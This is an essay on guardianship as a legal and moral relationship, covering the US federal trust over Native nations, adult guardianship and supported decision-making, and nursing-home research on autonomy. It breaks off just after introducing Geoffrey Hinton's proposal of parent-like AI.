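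Marshall had written that the tribes' relation to the United States "resembles" a ward's relation to his guardian, but Miller wrote that the tribes "are" wards. An ordinary guardian gets his powers from a court or a founder, who can also limit them. Miller derived the government's power from the tribes' need for protection, while admitting that the government had caused much of that need. By this reasoning, a guardian gains power over its wards by harming them. Miller had a real danger in mind, since he thought the people of the surrounding states were often the tribes' "deadliest enemies", and federal authority kept those states out of tribal affairs. But that authority also displaced the tribes' own ways of dealing with a murder, which Crow Dog's family had recently used.

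In 1887 Congress passed the General Allotment Act. Many of its supporters believed that private farms would make Indians prosperous. The president could divide a reservation into plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family, and the government would hold each plot in trust for its owner for 25 years. The government could also buy the remaining "surplus" land and open it to settlers.

The Medicine Lodge Treaty of 1867 seemed to protect the common land of the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache, because nobody could acquire it unless three-quarters of their adult men signed. This gave the tribes an immunity, in Hohfeld's sense. In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures on an agreement to allot the reservation and sell more than two million acres of it for $2 million. The government's agent certified that the tribes had 562 adult men, so 456 was enough. The agreement also gave land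 to the Indian agent and an army officer, as friends of the Indians.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the tribes soon protested that interpreters had deceived them. They later said they had been promised $2.50 an acre, when the agreement gave about $1. The Interior Department told the Senate that, based on a payment roll, the tribes had 639 men aged 21 or over, which left the agreement 23 signatures short. A council of the tribes petitioned Congress to reject the agreement, explaining that the land suited cattle and that their crops often failed. Congress made some changes, including adding grazing land and removing what the agent and the officer would have received, and ratified the agreement in 1900 without asking the tribes again. It did so in section 6 of a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho.

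Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, sued, but by the time he lost in January 1903, the land had been open to settlers for well over a year. The justices held that Congress had "plenary", or full, authority over tribal affairs and that no treaty could limit its power to care for the Indians. They presumed that Congress had acted in "perfect good faith" and would not examine its motives or count the signatures. The ruling gave the government full legal authority to disregard treaties, which it had been breaking for decades, as the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025) notes.

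The court feared that Congress might one day have to divide the land urgently and be unable to get the signatures. A guardian may have to overrule a child in an emergency, but there was no emergency in 1900, and these wards were adults who had made a bargain with their guardian about dividing the land. Congress's power over them was a very clear case of what Pettit describes as power that its holder can use at will and with impunity.

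The ruling set off what the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains calls "a frenzy of allotment". From 1906 Congress also let the interior secretary release wards early, by ending the trust on a plot if he judged its owner "competent". The owner could then sell the land, and the state could tax it. Officials toured the reservations looking for competent Indians. At some of the ceremonies they held, a man shot a last arrow and then put his hands to a plough to show that he had chosen a white farmer's life. Many owners had never asked to be released, and a good number soon lost their land to buyers, lenders or tax collectors.

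Native nations and their members held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. Much of the remaining land was desert or close to it. The United States, as guardian, had lost or disposed of roughly two-thirds of its wards' land while maintaining that it acted for their good.

### Wards dismissed

In August 1953 Congress resolved to make Indians subject to the same laws as other citizens "as rapidly as possible" and to end their status as wards. Under this policy, known as termination, Congress ended the federal government's relationship with more than 100 tribes and bands over the next decade or so. Their land generally left federal trust, their members lost federal health care and schooling, and state law and taxes applied to them.

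The Menominee of Wisconsin owned a forest and a sawmill. In 1951 they won about $8.5 million from the government for mismanaging the forest, and they wanted to distribute some of it to their members. Senator Arthur Watkins of Utah, the chief advocate of termination, told them that Congress would not release the money unless they agreed to the policy. The tribe had about 3,000 members. Those at a meeting voted 169 to 5 to accept termination in principle, and many said afterwards that they had thought they were voting for the payment. Termination took effect in 1961. The hospital closed, the former reservation became one of the poorest counties in Wisconsin, and the tribe's company sold lakeside plots to outsiders to raise money. In 1973 the Menominee, whose leaders included the social worker Ada Deer, persuaded Congress to restore the tribe's relationship with the federal government.

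The Menominee campaigned to get the federal government back as their guardian. They had governed themselves and run a business under its trusteeship, and when it ended they mainly lost protection for their land and services they believed the government owed them. President Richard Nixon made much the same argument to Congress in 1970. He said termination was based on the assumption that the government had taken on its responsibilities out of generosity and could drop them when it liked. In his view, it had taken them on in return for land and was still bound by them.

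In 1968 the Supreme Court held that the Menominee could still hunt and fish under their old treaty, because Congress had not clearly abolished that right. They had held it as a party to the treaty, and it outlasted the guardianship.

### When a court will enforce the trust

Tribes were meanwhile asking judges to decide what the United States owed them as their guardian. Before 1946 a tribe generally needed its guardian's permission, in the form of a special act of Congress, to sue the United States for damages. The Seminole Nation, which had such an act, claimed that federal officials had paid tribal money to Seminole leaders knowing that those leaders were stealing it. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that the government would be liable if this was true, and that judges should hold it to "the most exacting fiduciary standards". A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who must put another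 person's interests before their own.

Later cases depended on the details of particular statutes and regulations. On the Quinault reservation in Washington State, the government managed the timber on plots that it held in trust for individual Indians. Helen Mitchell and other owners said that it had sold their trees too cheaply and charged them too much for doing so. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the allotment act had created only a "limited" trust, which did not oblige the government to manage the timber well. The owners won in 1983 by relying on other statutes and regulations, under which officials ran almost every part of the timber business. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote both opinions, which concerned the same trees and the same alleged mismanagement.

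On one day in March 2003, the Supreme Court decided two cases about the government's duties as trustee. The White Mountain Apache won because a statute put an old army fort in trust for them and let the government use the buildings, which it had allowed to decay. The Navajo lost a case over coal royalties. In 1985 Interior Secretary Donald Hodel had met privately with a representative of Peabody Coal and then held back a decision that would have raised the company's royalty on Navajo coal to 20%. The Navajo, who didn't know about the meeting, settled for 12.5%. A private trustee who did this would be in serious legal trouble, but the court found that the mining statutes imposed no duty that Hodel had broken, and the tribe got no damages.

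Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Nation, found that the government could not say how much money it held for individual Indians. It had collected rent and royalties on their allotted land since 1887, and many of the records were missing or ruined. She sued in 1996 on behalf of hundreds of thousands of account holders. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that the government owed them an accounting, but the government never produced a full one. The plaintiffs had asked for tens of billions of dollars. One judge put the amount due at $455.6 million in 2008, and the two sides settled for $3.4 billion in December 2009. The account holders were to receive $1.4 billion, and most of the rest was to buy back plots that inheritance had split among many owners. Cobell died in 2011, before the first payments went out.

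In 2011 the Supreme Court narrowed the federal government's duties as trustee for tribes. The Jicarilla Apache Nation had sued over the government's management of its money and wanted to see the legal advice officials had received about it. A private trustee normally has to show beneficiaries such advice because it was obtained for their benefit. The court refused the request by seven votes to one. It reasoned that the government is a sovereign, not a private trustee, and has duties to tribes "only to the extent it expressly accepts those responsibilities", which lets the government set the terms of the trust.

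### Water for the Navajo

The Navajo reservation covers more than 17 million acres of Arizona, New Mexico and Utah. The Colorado River runs along its western edge, yet in some parts of the reservation as many as 91% of households lack access to water. The Navajo returned to this land under an 1868 treaty, after four years at Bosque Redondo, a camp where the army confined them and about 2,000 died. Bad water was among their main complaints there. The treaty made the reservation their "permanent home", and since 1908 the Supreme Court has held that land set aside for a tribe comes with a right to the water it needs.

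Nobody has worked out how much water the Navajo are entitled to. When Arizona and California fought over the Colorado in the 1950s, the federal government joined the case partly to protect the tribes. The Navajo came to doubt that it was protecting them, and in 1961 they asked to represent themselves. The government opposed the request, arguing that it already represented several tribes, but conceded that it had submitted no evidence of Navajo claims to the main river. The court did not let the Navajo join the case, and its 1964 decree gave water to five other tribes.

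After decades of letters to officials brought no progress, the Navajo sued to make the government determine how much water they needed and devise a plan to provide it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them, five to four, in *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the treaty obliged the United States to build schools and a chapel and to supply seeds for three years, but not to secure water. He reasoned that the government's control over the river could not create that duty, just as holding the land in trust did not oblige it to farm there. Because more water for one user in the dry West usually means less for another, he thought Congress and the president should decide how to allocate it.

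Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that the majority had rejected "a request the Navajo Nation never made". In his view, the Navajo wanted the government to identify the water it held for them and, if it was misusing any, to plan how to stop. He argued that anyone who manages another person's property owes the owner an account of it, even if no document calls the manager a trustee. He compared the tribe's treatment since the 1950s to a visit to the Department of Motor Vehicles where each clerk sends you to a different queue.

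Kavanaugh had some grounds for his reading. The complaint did ask for a plan to meet the tribe's needs, and the tribe's lawyer would not rule out construction. But the majority could have ordered only the accounting, and it expressly refused to do even that. The lawyer in the grandmother's trust could never refuse to tell the girl how many shares were in the fund. A beneficiary who doesn't know what her trustee holds can't tell whether he has taken any of it. Under the ruling, the Navajo still have a claim against government interference with their water, and they may ask to join future cases about the river.

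Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the majority but wanted to go further. He wrote that "trust" might mean only that Indians trust the government to do right, as many citizens do, or it might mean a legal arrangement with enforceable duties, and he accused the court of blurring the two. He found it strange that judges had used one idea to justify both Congress's power to abolish tribal rights and the rule for reading unclear laws in the tribes' favour. Thomas suggested that the rule has no basis without an enforceable trust duty (Fletcher, 2023, *Supreme Court rules 5-4 against Navajo Nation in water rights dispute*). Gorsuch based the rule on ordinary contract law, in which a court reads an unclear term against the party that drafted it.

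Tribes have since done best when they could cite a specific text. In April 2024 a federal appeals court let the Ute Tribe of Utah pursue a claim that the government had neglected irrigation works it held in trust, but rejected the claim that the government had to secure new water for the tribe. That June the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the San Carlos Apache and Northern Arapaho, holding that the wording of a statute and their contracts required the government to pay more of the overheads of tribes that run their own health services. In May 2025 the court declined to hear a religious-freedom challenge to the transfer of Oak Flat, an Arizona site sacred to the Western Apache, to a copper company. Justices Gorsuch and Thomas dissented.

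### A debt or a colonial relic

Native people disagree about whether to defend the trust. Those who do generally see it as a debt, because their nations gave up most of a continent in return for the government's promises of land, health care, schools and protection. Cobell's lawsuit and the Navajo one both made sense on this view. After the Navajo lost, their president, Buu Nygren, was disappointed but found it "reassuring that four justices understood our case", according to the Sierra Club's *Supreme Court Rules Against Navajo Nation in Colorado River Case*.

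Even plenary power has Native defenders. Congress passed the Indian Child Welfare Act in 1978 because state agencies and private adopters had removed large numbers of Native children from their families. When opponents asked the Supreme Court to strike the law down, nearly 500 tribes defended it, and the court upheld it a week before the Navajo ruling. The State Bar of Montana's *2023 US Supreme Court decisions impacting Indian Country* places the child welfare decision in the context of the long federal history of taking Native children for boarding schools. The law rests on the same broad authority over Indian affairs that the court relied on to rule against Lone Wolf, so tribes that want to keep the law have reason to be careful about attacking that authority.

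Other Native thinkers want to replace the guardianship altogether. In 1972 a caravan of activists, the Trail of Broken Treaties, drove to Washington with 20 demands, including that Congress repeal the 1871 ban on treaties and deal with all Indians through treaties again. Vine Deloria Jr, a Standing Rock Sioux lawyer and writer, defended the idea two years later and argued that tribes could be small protected nations, much as Marshall had described in 1832. The Lumbee legal scholar Robert A. Williams Jr has argued that judges who cite Marshall's opinions perpetuate the racist picture of Indians behind those opinions. Doctrine of Discovery's *The Marshall Trilogy* is part of a series that interprets the opinions as texts of domination. In the 1831 opinion, Marshall did say that the United States asserted a title to Cherokee land "independent of their will".

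The critics are right about where the guardianship came from. But Lone Wolf had a treaty with a very clear clause about signatures, and it failed him because the stronger party's own judges decided what force it had. A new treaty would have the same weakness unless somebody else could enforce it. Giving up the trust first, in the hope of a treaty later, would also look much like termination. In practice, many tribes combine the two positions. Since 1975 they have been able to take over federal programmes and run them with federal money, which treats the trust as a debt and removes much of the supervision.

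In Lone Wolf's case, the Supreme Court had presumed that Congress acted in good faith. In 1980 it refused to do so again, and held that the United States owed the Sioux compensation for taking the Black Hills in 1877. The Sioux have never accepted the money, which has grown with interest to well over $1 billion, because they want the land.

Some Native leaders have appealed to authorities outside the country that ruled them. In 1923 Deskaheh, a Cayuga chief from the Six Nations in Canada, travelled to Geneva to bring his people's complaint against the Canadian government to the League of Nations. The League never gave him a hearing.

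The League of Nations also had wards. After the First World War it put former German and Ottoman territories under the rule of other countries, and its Covenant called the well-being of their peoples "a sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa received a mandate to govern South West Africa, now Namibia, and later extended apartheid to it. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued South Africa at the International Court of Justice in 1960. In 1966 the judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the case against Ethiopia and Liberia. The court held that neither country had a legal right of its own to complain about how South Africa treated the inhabitants, because South Africa had owed its duty towards them to the League, which no longer existed. The inhabitants could not sue either, since only states can bring cases there. The UN General Assembly declared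 the mandate over that October, and in 1971 the court advised, by 13 votes to 2, that South Africa was occupying the territory illegally. It described the injured party as a people who had to look to the international community for help. Namibia became independent in 1990.

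## Adults placed under guardianship

American courts also make individual adults wards. A judge finds that someone can't make her own decisions and appoints another adult to make them for her. About 1.3 million Americans have such a guardian, according to the National Council on Disability's *NCD Report Examines "Civil Death" of the Rights of People with Disabilities* (2018). "Civil death" is an old legal term for treating a living person as dead under the law. Many of these wards can explain clearly what they want, so their guardians need a reason to overrule them.

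### What the judge transfers

A guardianship case usually begins when a relative, a hospital or a social services department files a petition. The court normally sends someone to visit the adult, and the judge reads a report from a doctor or psychologist and holds a hearing. Most states require clear and convincing evidence that the adult cannot look after herself or manage her affairs. The judge then decides which of the adult's legal powers to transfer. A guardian of the person chooses where she lives and consents to her medical treatment, while a guardian of her property, whom many states call a conservator, controls her money. She may also lose the power to sign contracts, to marry and, in some states, to vote.

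The legal basis for guardianship is *parens patriae* ("parent of the country"), the doctrine that the state may look after people who can't protect themselves. State laws generally require judges to transfer only the powers a guardian needs. But *Between the convention and conventional practice*, a study of Israeli social workers, points out that guardianship is often "plenary", covering most parts of life. The US Supreme Court also called Congress's power over the Kiowa "plenary".

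An adult ward should be better protected than the Kiowa were, because a judge continues to supervise the guardian. Guardians usually have to report to the court every year, and the judge can dismiss them. In practice, this supervision is often poor. The council's full report, *Beyond Guardianship* (2018), found that courts lack the money, technology and training to monitor guardians, according to a summary from ANCOR, an association of disability service providers. The report also found that judges often declare people incapable on weak evidence.

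One case in Nevada shows how little protection a court order can give. In 2013 April Parks, a professional guardian, arrived at the home of Rudy and Rennie North, a retired couple, and told them she was now in charge of them and they had to leave. The journalist Rachel Aviv reported in 2017 that the Norths had not known about any hearing. Parks had many other wards and paid herself from their savings. She later pleaded guilty to exploiting some of them and went to prison.

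Nobody knows how typical Parks was. Even the figure of 1.3 million is an estimate, because many states don't know how many guardianships their courts have open. *VOR, "a Voice Of Reason", comments on a National Council on Disability* (2018), from a group that represents families of people with severe intellectual disabilities, argues that without reliable data the council couldn't know whether the system needed reform. The lack of data does make it hard to know how common abuse is, but a court that can't count its wards is unlikely to be checking on them.

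A ward who wants her powers back has to ask the court, usually with evidence that she has recovered or never needed a guardian. A California court put the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship in 2008. Over the next 13 years she released albums and performed a long run of shows in Las Vegas, while her father and others controlled her money and much of her life. Her work did little to free her, because anyone who thought the conservatorship was helping could credit it for her success. In June 2021 she told the judge she hadn't known she could ask for it to end, and the court ended it that November.

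### Jenny Hatch

Margaret Jean Hatch, known as Jenny, has Down syndrome and an IQ of about 50. She worked at a thrift store in Newport News, Virginia, for her friends Kelly Morris and Jim Talbert, who took her in after she had a bicycle accident in 2012. The Press Herald reports that after two and a half months, the couple let a caseworker move her to a group home because they believed she could not otherwise qualify for a Medicaid waiver, which pays for help at home and in the community. She got the waiver and moved back in with them on 6 August. Two days later her mother and stepfather, Julia and Richard Ross, petitioned to become her guardians.

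Hatch spent much of the next year in group homes against her wishes. Early in one hearing she stood up and interrupted the judge, according to The Japan Times' *Woman with Down syndrome pushes for her independence* (2013). "I don't need guardianship," she told him. "I don't want it." He ordered court staff to remove her.

On 2 August 2013, Judge David Pugh rejected the guardianship bid by Hatch's parents. He still held that she needed a guardian, but he took her preferences into account and appointed Morris and Talbert (ABA Journal, *Woman with Down syndrome wins court case when judge rejects guardianship bid*). They were to serve for one year and help her become more independent (Disability Scoop, *Woman With Down Syndrome Prevails In Guardianship Dispute*). The Autistic Self Advocacy Network's *Disability Community Celebrates Guardianship Decision For Adult Woman With Down Syndrome* claimed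 that Pugh had refused guardianship and given Hatch full control of her life, but she gained that control only after the year ended.

Hatch was still a ward for a year, but she had in effect chosen her guardians, and their power would end on a fixed date whatever they thought of her progress. Both were large improvements on what her parents had asked for.

Her parents also had good arguments. They had known her all her life, and a court might reasonably worry about a woman whose guardians are also her employers. Everyone in the courtroom said they wanted what was good for her. She won with the help of expert lawyers, more than a dozen supporters in the public seats, and a couple willing to house her. A woman with the same abilities but without that help would probably have ended up in the group home.

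### From best interests to will and preferences

Hatch's lawyers drew on ideas from the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Under Article 12, disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". The United States signed the convention, but the Senate fell a few votes short of ratifying it in 2012, so it doesn't bind American courts.

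Legal capacity means being able to hold rights and to use them, for example by signing a lease. Mental capacity means skill at making decisions, which varies between people and from day to day. *Supported Decision Making in South America* describes three grounds on which states have taken away legal capacity because of doubts about mental capacity. Some states look at a person's diagnosis, some at how her past decisions turned out, and some at how well she makes decisions. English law uses the third approach and applies it to one decision at a time. This is much less restrictive than plenary guardianship, since a man who can't manage an investment may still choose where to live.

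The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert body that monitors the convention, rejects all three. Its *General comment No. 1* (2014) interprets Article 12 to mean that nobody should ever lose legal capacity, even for a single decision, for failing a test of mental capacity. It tells governments to replace guardianship with support. Guardians have traditionally decided according to the ward's "best interests". When serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee instead calls for the "best interpretation" of her "will and preferences".

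The two standards can give different answers. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia has lived for 50 years in a draughty farmhouse and has always told her children she would rather die there than move. Under a best-interests test, her children may well decide to move her to a warm nursing home with a doctor nearby. Under the committee's test, they would have to give great weight to what she told them, even if she can no longer repeat it.

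Not every government accepts the committee's reading. When Canada and Australia ratified the convention, they declared that they understood it to allow some decisions on another person's behalf. They can point to Article 12, which requires that measures affecting legal capacity last for the shortest time possible and undergo regular independent review. Requiring such measures to be brief would be odd if they only helped people make their own decisions. The committee has not softened its position. In 2025 it told North Korea to abolish guardianship and "all forms of substituted decision-making", according to a compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

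### Deciding with help

Supported decision-making is the committee's alternative. The ACLU, which backed Hatch, describes a model in which a disabled person picks a team of people who have agreed to advise and help her. A man with an intellectual disability who wants to rent a flat might use it like this:

1. He chooses his supporters, perhaps his sister and a former teacher, and they agree to help.
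2. They write down which decisions he wants help with and what each supporter will do. His sister may see his bank statements, for instance, but not his medical records.
3. When he finds a flat, they go through the lease with him in plain language. They might work out what he would have left each week after paying the rent, or take the bus there with him at night.
4. He decides. If his sister thinks the flat is a mistake, she can tell him so, but she can't refuse for him.
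5. The supporters help him explain his decision to the landlord, and he signs.
6. He can change the agreement or drop a supporter whenever he likes.

A man who makes decisions with his sister's support keeps every legal power he had, in Hohfeld's terms, and she gains none. Under guardianship she would sign, and his objection would have no legal effect. Support still leaves room for pressure, because a man who relies on his sister for company and lifts to work may sign whatever she puts in front of him. Since he is legally free, a court has less reason to look into it. The committee therefore asks for safeguards against abuse and insists that support be voluntary and available to everyone, whatever their income or impairment (*Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention*).

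Texas wrote supported decision-making agreements into law in 2015. Nearly 40 American states now recognise supported decision-making in some form of legislation, according to *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline*. These laws generally add it as an option without abolishing guardianship. The paper's title refers to a common route into guardianship, in which schools advise parents to apply for it as a disabled teenager turns 18.

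Peru went much further in September 2018, when a decree gave disabled adults full legal capacity and ended "interdiction", the court order that had declared them incapable. They may now name supporters before a notary or a judge. If someone can't make her wishes known at all, a judge can appoint a supporter, who must act on the best interpretation of her will. Peru kept the old kind of guardian for spendthrifts and habitual drunkards, so an alcoholic may now have less control over his affairs than a man with a severe intellectual disability.

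A Colombian law banned new interdictions in August 2019 and gave judges three years from August 2021 to review those already in force. Support agreements under the law last up to five years, after which the person has to make a new one.

Spain followed in 2021, abolishing full guardianship for adults and making support the rule. Its judges can still appoint a *curador*, who usually assists a person but may in exceptional cases decide for him, and they must review the arrangement regularly. Days after the law took effect, the Spanish Supreme Court heard the case of a man who compulsively filled his home with rubbish. His neighbours had complained, and he wanted no help. The judges upheld support measures against his will, including the cleaning of his home. They wrote that it would be a "social cruelty" to abandon him when his disorder kept him from seeing how he was living. The committee,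 however, doesn't count a measure as support if the person has refused it.

### The charge of abandonment

Doctors had shared the Spanish judges' worry for years. In *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015, Melvyn Freeman and colleagues criticized the general comment as a threat to the people it was meant to free. During a psychosis, a man might become convinced that his family is poisoning him and refuse both food and treatment. If no one may ever overrule him, he keeps his legal capacity but may die. Freeman and colleagues argued that he could also lose his liberty, because someone who goes without treatment may commit a crime and be imprisoned.

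Matthé Scholten and Jakov Gather (2018), writing in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, proposed a compromise in which doctors would first give a patient all the support she could use and only then assess whether she could make the decision. If she could not, someone else would decide, guided by her values. Scholten and Gather think this test need not discriminate, provided doctors apply it to everyone, asking a banker delirious with fever the same questions as a woman with schizophrenia.

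The committee's defenders reply that they don't want to abandon anyone, and that Article 12 obliges states to provide support. When nobody can make out what a person wants, they propose relying on the best interpretation of her will and preferences. The Canadian researchers Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner had worked out a version of this in 2010, in which a facilitator makes decisions for such a person based on what those closest to her know of her life. Critics think this is still guardianship, and they have a point, because someone else makes the decisions. But the facilitator, unlike the old guardian, has to work out what the person would want, and others who know the person can challenge the facilitator's conclusions.

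This reply doesn't help the man who refuses food, because his wishes are clear. The psychiatrist George Szmukler suggests separating a person's will, meaning his long-held commitments, from his preferences, meaning what he wants at the moment. If the man has always enjoyed his life and his family, doctors who feed him act on his will against his present preference. Some people settle the question by writing, while they are well, that doctors should treat them in a crisis whatever they say at the time. But many people leave no such instructions, and a doctor who can tell a patient what he really wants has a good deal of power over him.

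Some of the people concerned want others to have this power. *Legal capacity, mental capacity and supported decision-making* (Craigie, Bach and colleagues, 2019) reports a discussion between lawyers, philosophers and others with very different views of Article 12. Graham Morgan of the Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland, a co-author, has a diagnosis of schizophrenia. He has lived for years under a compulsory treatment order and has said he believes it has kept him alive.

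VOR, the families' group, objects instead that self-determination is largely out of reach for adults with the most severe disabilities. An agreement with supporters means nothing to a woman who can't understand what an agreement is. The facilitator role that Bach and Kerzner describe suits her fairly well, but her parents may wonder what they gain by giving up the title of guardian.

Freeman's argument justifies overruling some people in some emergencies, and the committee has no convincing answer to it. The argument is much weaker as a justification for plenary guardianship with no end date. Neither Freeman nor Scholten and Gather would have to defend the Rosses' petition, because Hatch could explain where she wanted to live and why.

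### Plants and film nights

Hatch told the court she didn't want a guardian, but some wards might be happier with one. The best-known experiment on how people are affected when others make decisions for them took place in a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut, in the 1970s. Its residents were not legal wards, but the staff made most decisions for them. The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin chose two floors with similar residents and randomly picked which floor would get which treatment.

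The home's administrator gave friendly speeches to residents on two floors and wanted both groups to be happy. The administrator told fourth-floor residents that they were responsible for themselves. They could choose a houseplant to look after and which night to watch a film. On the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents. They got plants too, but the nurses watered the plants and the staff chose the film night.

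Three weeks later, residents on the fourth floor had improved more in alertness, activity and general well-being than those on the second, according to *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). The change in happiness was modest. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* gives average scores on an eight-point scale, which rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. Only 45 residents, about half of those in the study, gave usable answers.

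The follow-up made the experiment famous. Rodin and Langer went back after 18 months and reported in 1977 that 7 of the 47 residents in the responsibility group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the other group. They calculated a z-score of 3.14, which would make a difference that large very unlikely to arise by chance. In 1978 they published a correction, which Hall quotes in *Hotels and houseplants*. The correct z-score was 1.73, and they now called the result "only marginally significant".

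Green (2014), a psychologist who looked up the correction for a teachers' mailing list, reports the corrected figure as 1.74, with a probability of about 8%. If the treatment had made no difference, about one in 12 such experiments would still show a gap at least this wide. Psychologists generally want that chance to be one in 20 or lower. The psychologist James Coyne found that other researchers had cited the study 848 times and the correction six times (McKnight's, *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*).

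Hall raises a more basic problem. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors rather than individual residents to treatments, so the fourth floor might have had more sunshine, fitter residents or kinder nurses. But his conclusion that there was no true effect on deaths goes too far. The share of residents who died was twice as large in one group as in the other, and 91 people on two floors are too few to show why.

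Richard Schulz ran a related experiment in a retirement home, where students visited the residents. One group chose when the visits happened and how long they lasted, a second only knew the times in advance, a third got visits at random, and a fourth got none. Residents who could control or predict the visits did equally well, and better than the rest, so the benefit may have come from knowing what would happen. After the study ended and the students stopped coming, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the residents up over several years. They found in 1978 that the two groups that had improved had since declined sharply, while the others had stayed much the same.

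This is a warning to any guardian who plans to hand over control as an experiment. Giving people something to look forward to and then taking it away may be worse than never offering it, though the evidence is tentative because each of Schulz's groups had only about ten people.

Most later studies are small or don't establish causation. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, which reworked Langer and Rodin's idea, compared 14 residents with 14 others. Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences*, combined 18 studies and found a correlation of 0.33 between residents' sense of autonomy and their well-being, which is fairly large for psychology. Feeling controlled had a weaker link with doing badly, at -0.16. These links may arise because healthier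 residents get to decide more for themselves. The measures also overlap, since the researchers counted feeling capable and close to other people as part of autonomy. They found only two randomised trials, in which supporting autonomy reduced anxiety and increased physical activity.

The same doubt applies to *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality*, which followed people for 12 years and found that those who felt more in control were less likely to die during that time. The paper describes a causal link, but people who are becoming frail have good reason to feel that they are losing control.

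*Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care*, a review of earlier research, found that residents wanted to choose what to eat and wear, when to sleep and who could visit, and that they saw being allowed to choose as a sign of respect. Adults considered legally incapable have had less chance to express their views. *Mental capacity legislation in the UK* found only 12 studies of their experiences and those of their carers, and rated just four as high quality.

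There is very little good evidence that supported decision-making improves people's lives. The evaluations are mostly of small pilots with no comparison group. In a Massachusetts pilot, nine people used supported decision-making for about two years, and evaluators reported that the participants became more confident and that nobody had abused them. That is encouraging, but people who volunteer for a pilot usually have supporters they can trust.

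Psychiatrists have tested something similar more rigorously. In a joint crisis plan, a patient and her doctors agree in advance how to treat her if she becomes very ill. Claire Henderson and colleagues found in 2004 that 13% of patients with a plan were later compulsorily admitted or treated, compared with 27% of those without one. Graham Thornicroft and colleagues repeated the trial in 2013 with 569 patients and found almost no difference, with 18% of patients with a plan and 20% of those without one. They also found that many clinicians had not taken the plans seriously, although patients who have written down their wishes still depend on clinicians to read them.

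### Some mother's child

The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay thinks the whole debate puts too much weight on deciding for oneself. Her daughter Sesha, now middle-aged, has severe intellectual disabilities and cerebral palsy. Sesha doesn't speak and needs help with nearly everything. She also loves music and shows great affection for the people around her.

In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay argued that dependence is a normal part of human life. Everyone begins as a helpless infant, most people are seriously ill at some point, and many become frail before they die. Political philosophers such as John Rawls imagined society as a bargain between independent adults, which leaves out Kittay's daughter Sesha and the people who look after her. Kittay starts from the idea that each person is "some mother's child". Every adult is alive because someone once thought them worth feeding and washing,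 and Sesha has the same claim to care as anybody else. Kittay holds that dignity can lie in caring and being cared for as much as in reason or independence, so needing a guardian does not diminish a person's dignity.

If Kittay means the worth that every person has whatever happens to them, no experiment could prove her wrong. But she also claims that people can depend heavily on others and still flourish, and the nursing-home research is relevant to that claim. Residents on both of Langer and Rodin's floors depended on the staff for meals and medicine. The floors differed in how much the residents decided, so the experiment didn't show that dependence itself does harm. Bradshaw and colleagues add that residents who feel listened to are more willing to rely on their carers. Independence and good care may go together more often than Kittay's opponents suppose.

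Another finding fits Kittay's view less well. Residents on the second floor, where kind staff took full responsibility for them, seem to have done worse. A guardian who agrees with Kittay that dependence is nothing to be ashamed of could easily do too much for the person in their care.

Disabled activists have long made a similar complaint. Judith Heumann, who used a wheelchair and helped to found the independent living movement in the United States, said that independence meant making one's own decisions, not doing everything without help. A woman who needs help getting dressed can hire her own assistant, choose her clothes and dismiss the assistant for being rude. Activists who worked hard for that arrangement don't want to be told that dependence is natural, because the staff of institutions used to tell them much the same.

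Sesha can't hire or dismiss anyone. But in *Learning from My Daughter* (2019), Kittay argues that looking after someone counts as care only if the person accepts it as such, or would if she could. A carer who forces food on a woman who keeps turning her head away may be doing her duty, but she has not yet cared for the woman. This brings Kittay closer to the UN committee than one might expect, since both make the guardian answer to the ward's own responses. It also lets people who can't speak object if somebody is paying attention.

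A chapter in *Love's Labor* takes its title from Peggy, who looked after Sesha for many years and had to learn to work at her pace: "Not my way, Sesha. Your way. Slowly." Peggy was unusually good at her job, and Sesha had parents at home who would have noticed if she wasn't. Most adults with disabilities like Sesha's will outlive their parents. Someone from outside then has to visit often enough to notice when they turn their heads away. In the United States, that job falls largely to the courts, which can't say how many people they have under guardianship.

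## Parents and children, and the proposal to give AI maternal instincts

Parents control their children far more completely than most guardians control adults. They decide what a child eats, where she sleeps and whom she sees, without first needing a hearing to establish that they are fit to do so. The philosopher Robert Noggle, in *Special Agents*, points out that the same relationship would count as paternalistic oppression if its subjects were adults. Yet hardly anyone wants to abolish it, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed it as a model for how people might live with machines far more intelligent than themselves.

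### Power that comes from a duty

John Locke wrote about parental power to rebut Sir Robert Filmer, who had claimed that kings inherit an absolute power that God first gave to Adam as a father. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke argued that fathers have no such power to pass on. He wrote that children are not born equal to adults but are born to become so, and he compared their parents' rule to swaddling clothes, which support a baby and drop away as he grows. Locke saw nothing degrading in this, since even an infant king remains king while he obeys his mother and his nurse.

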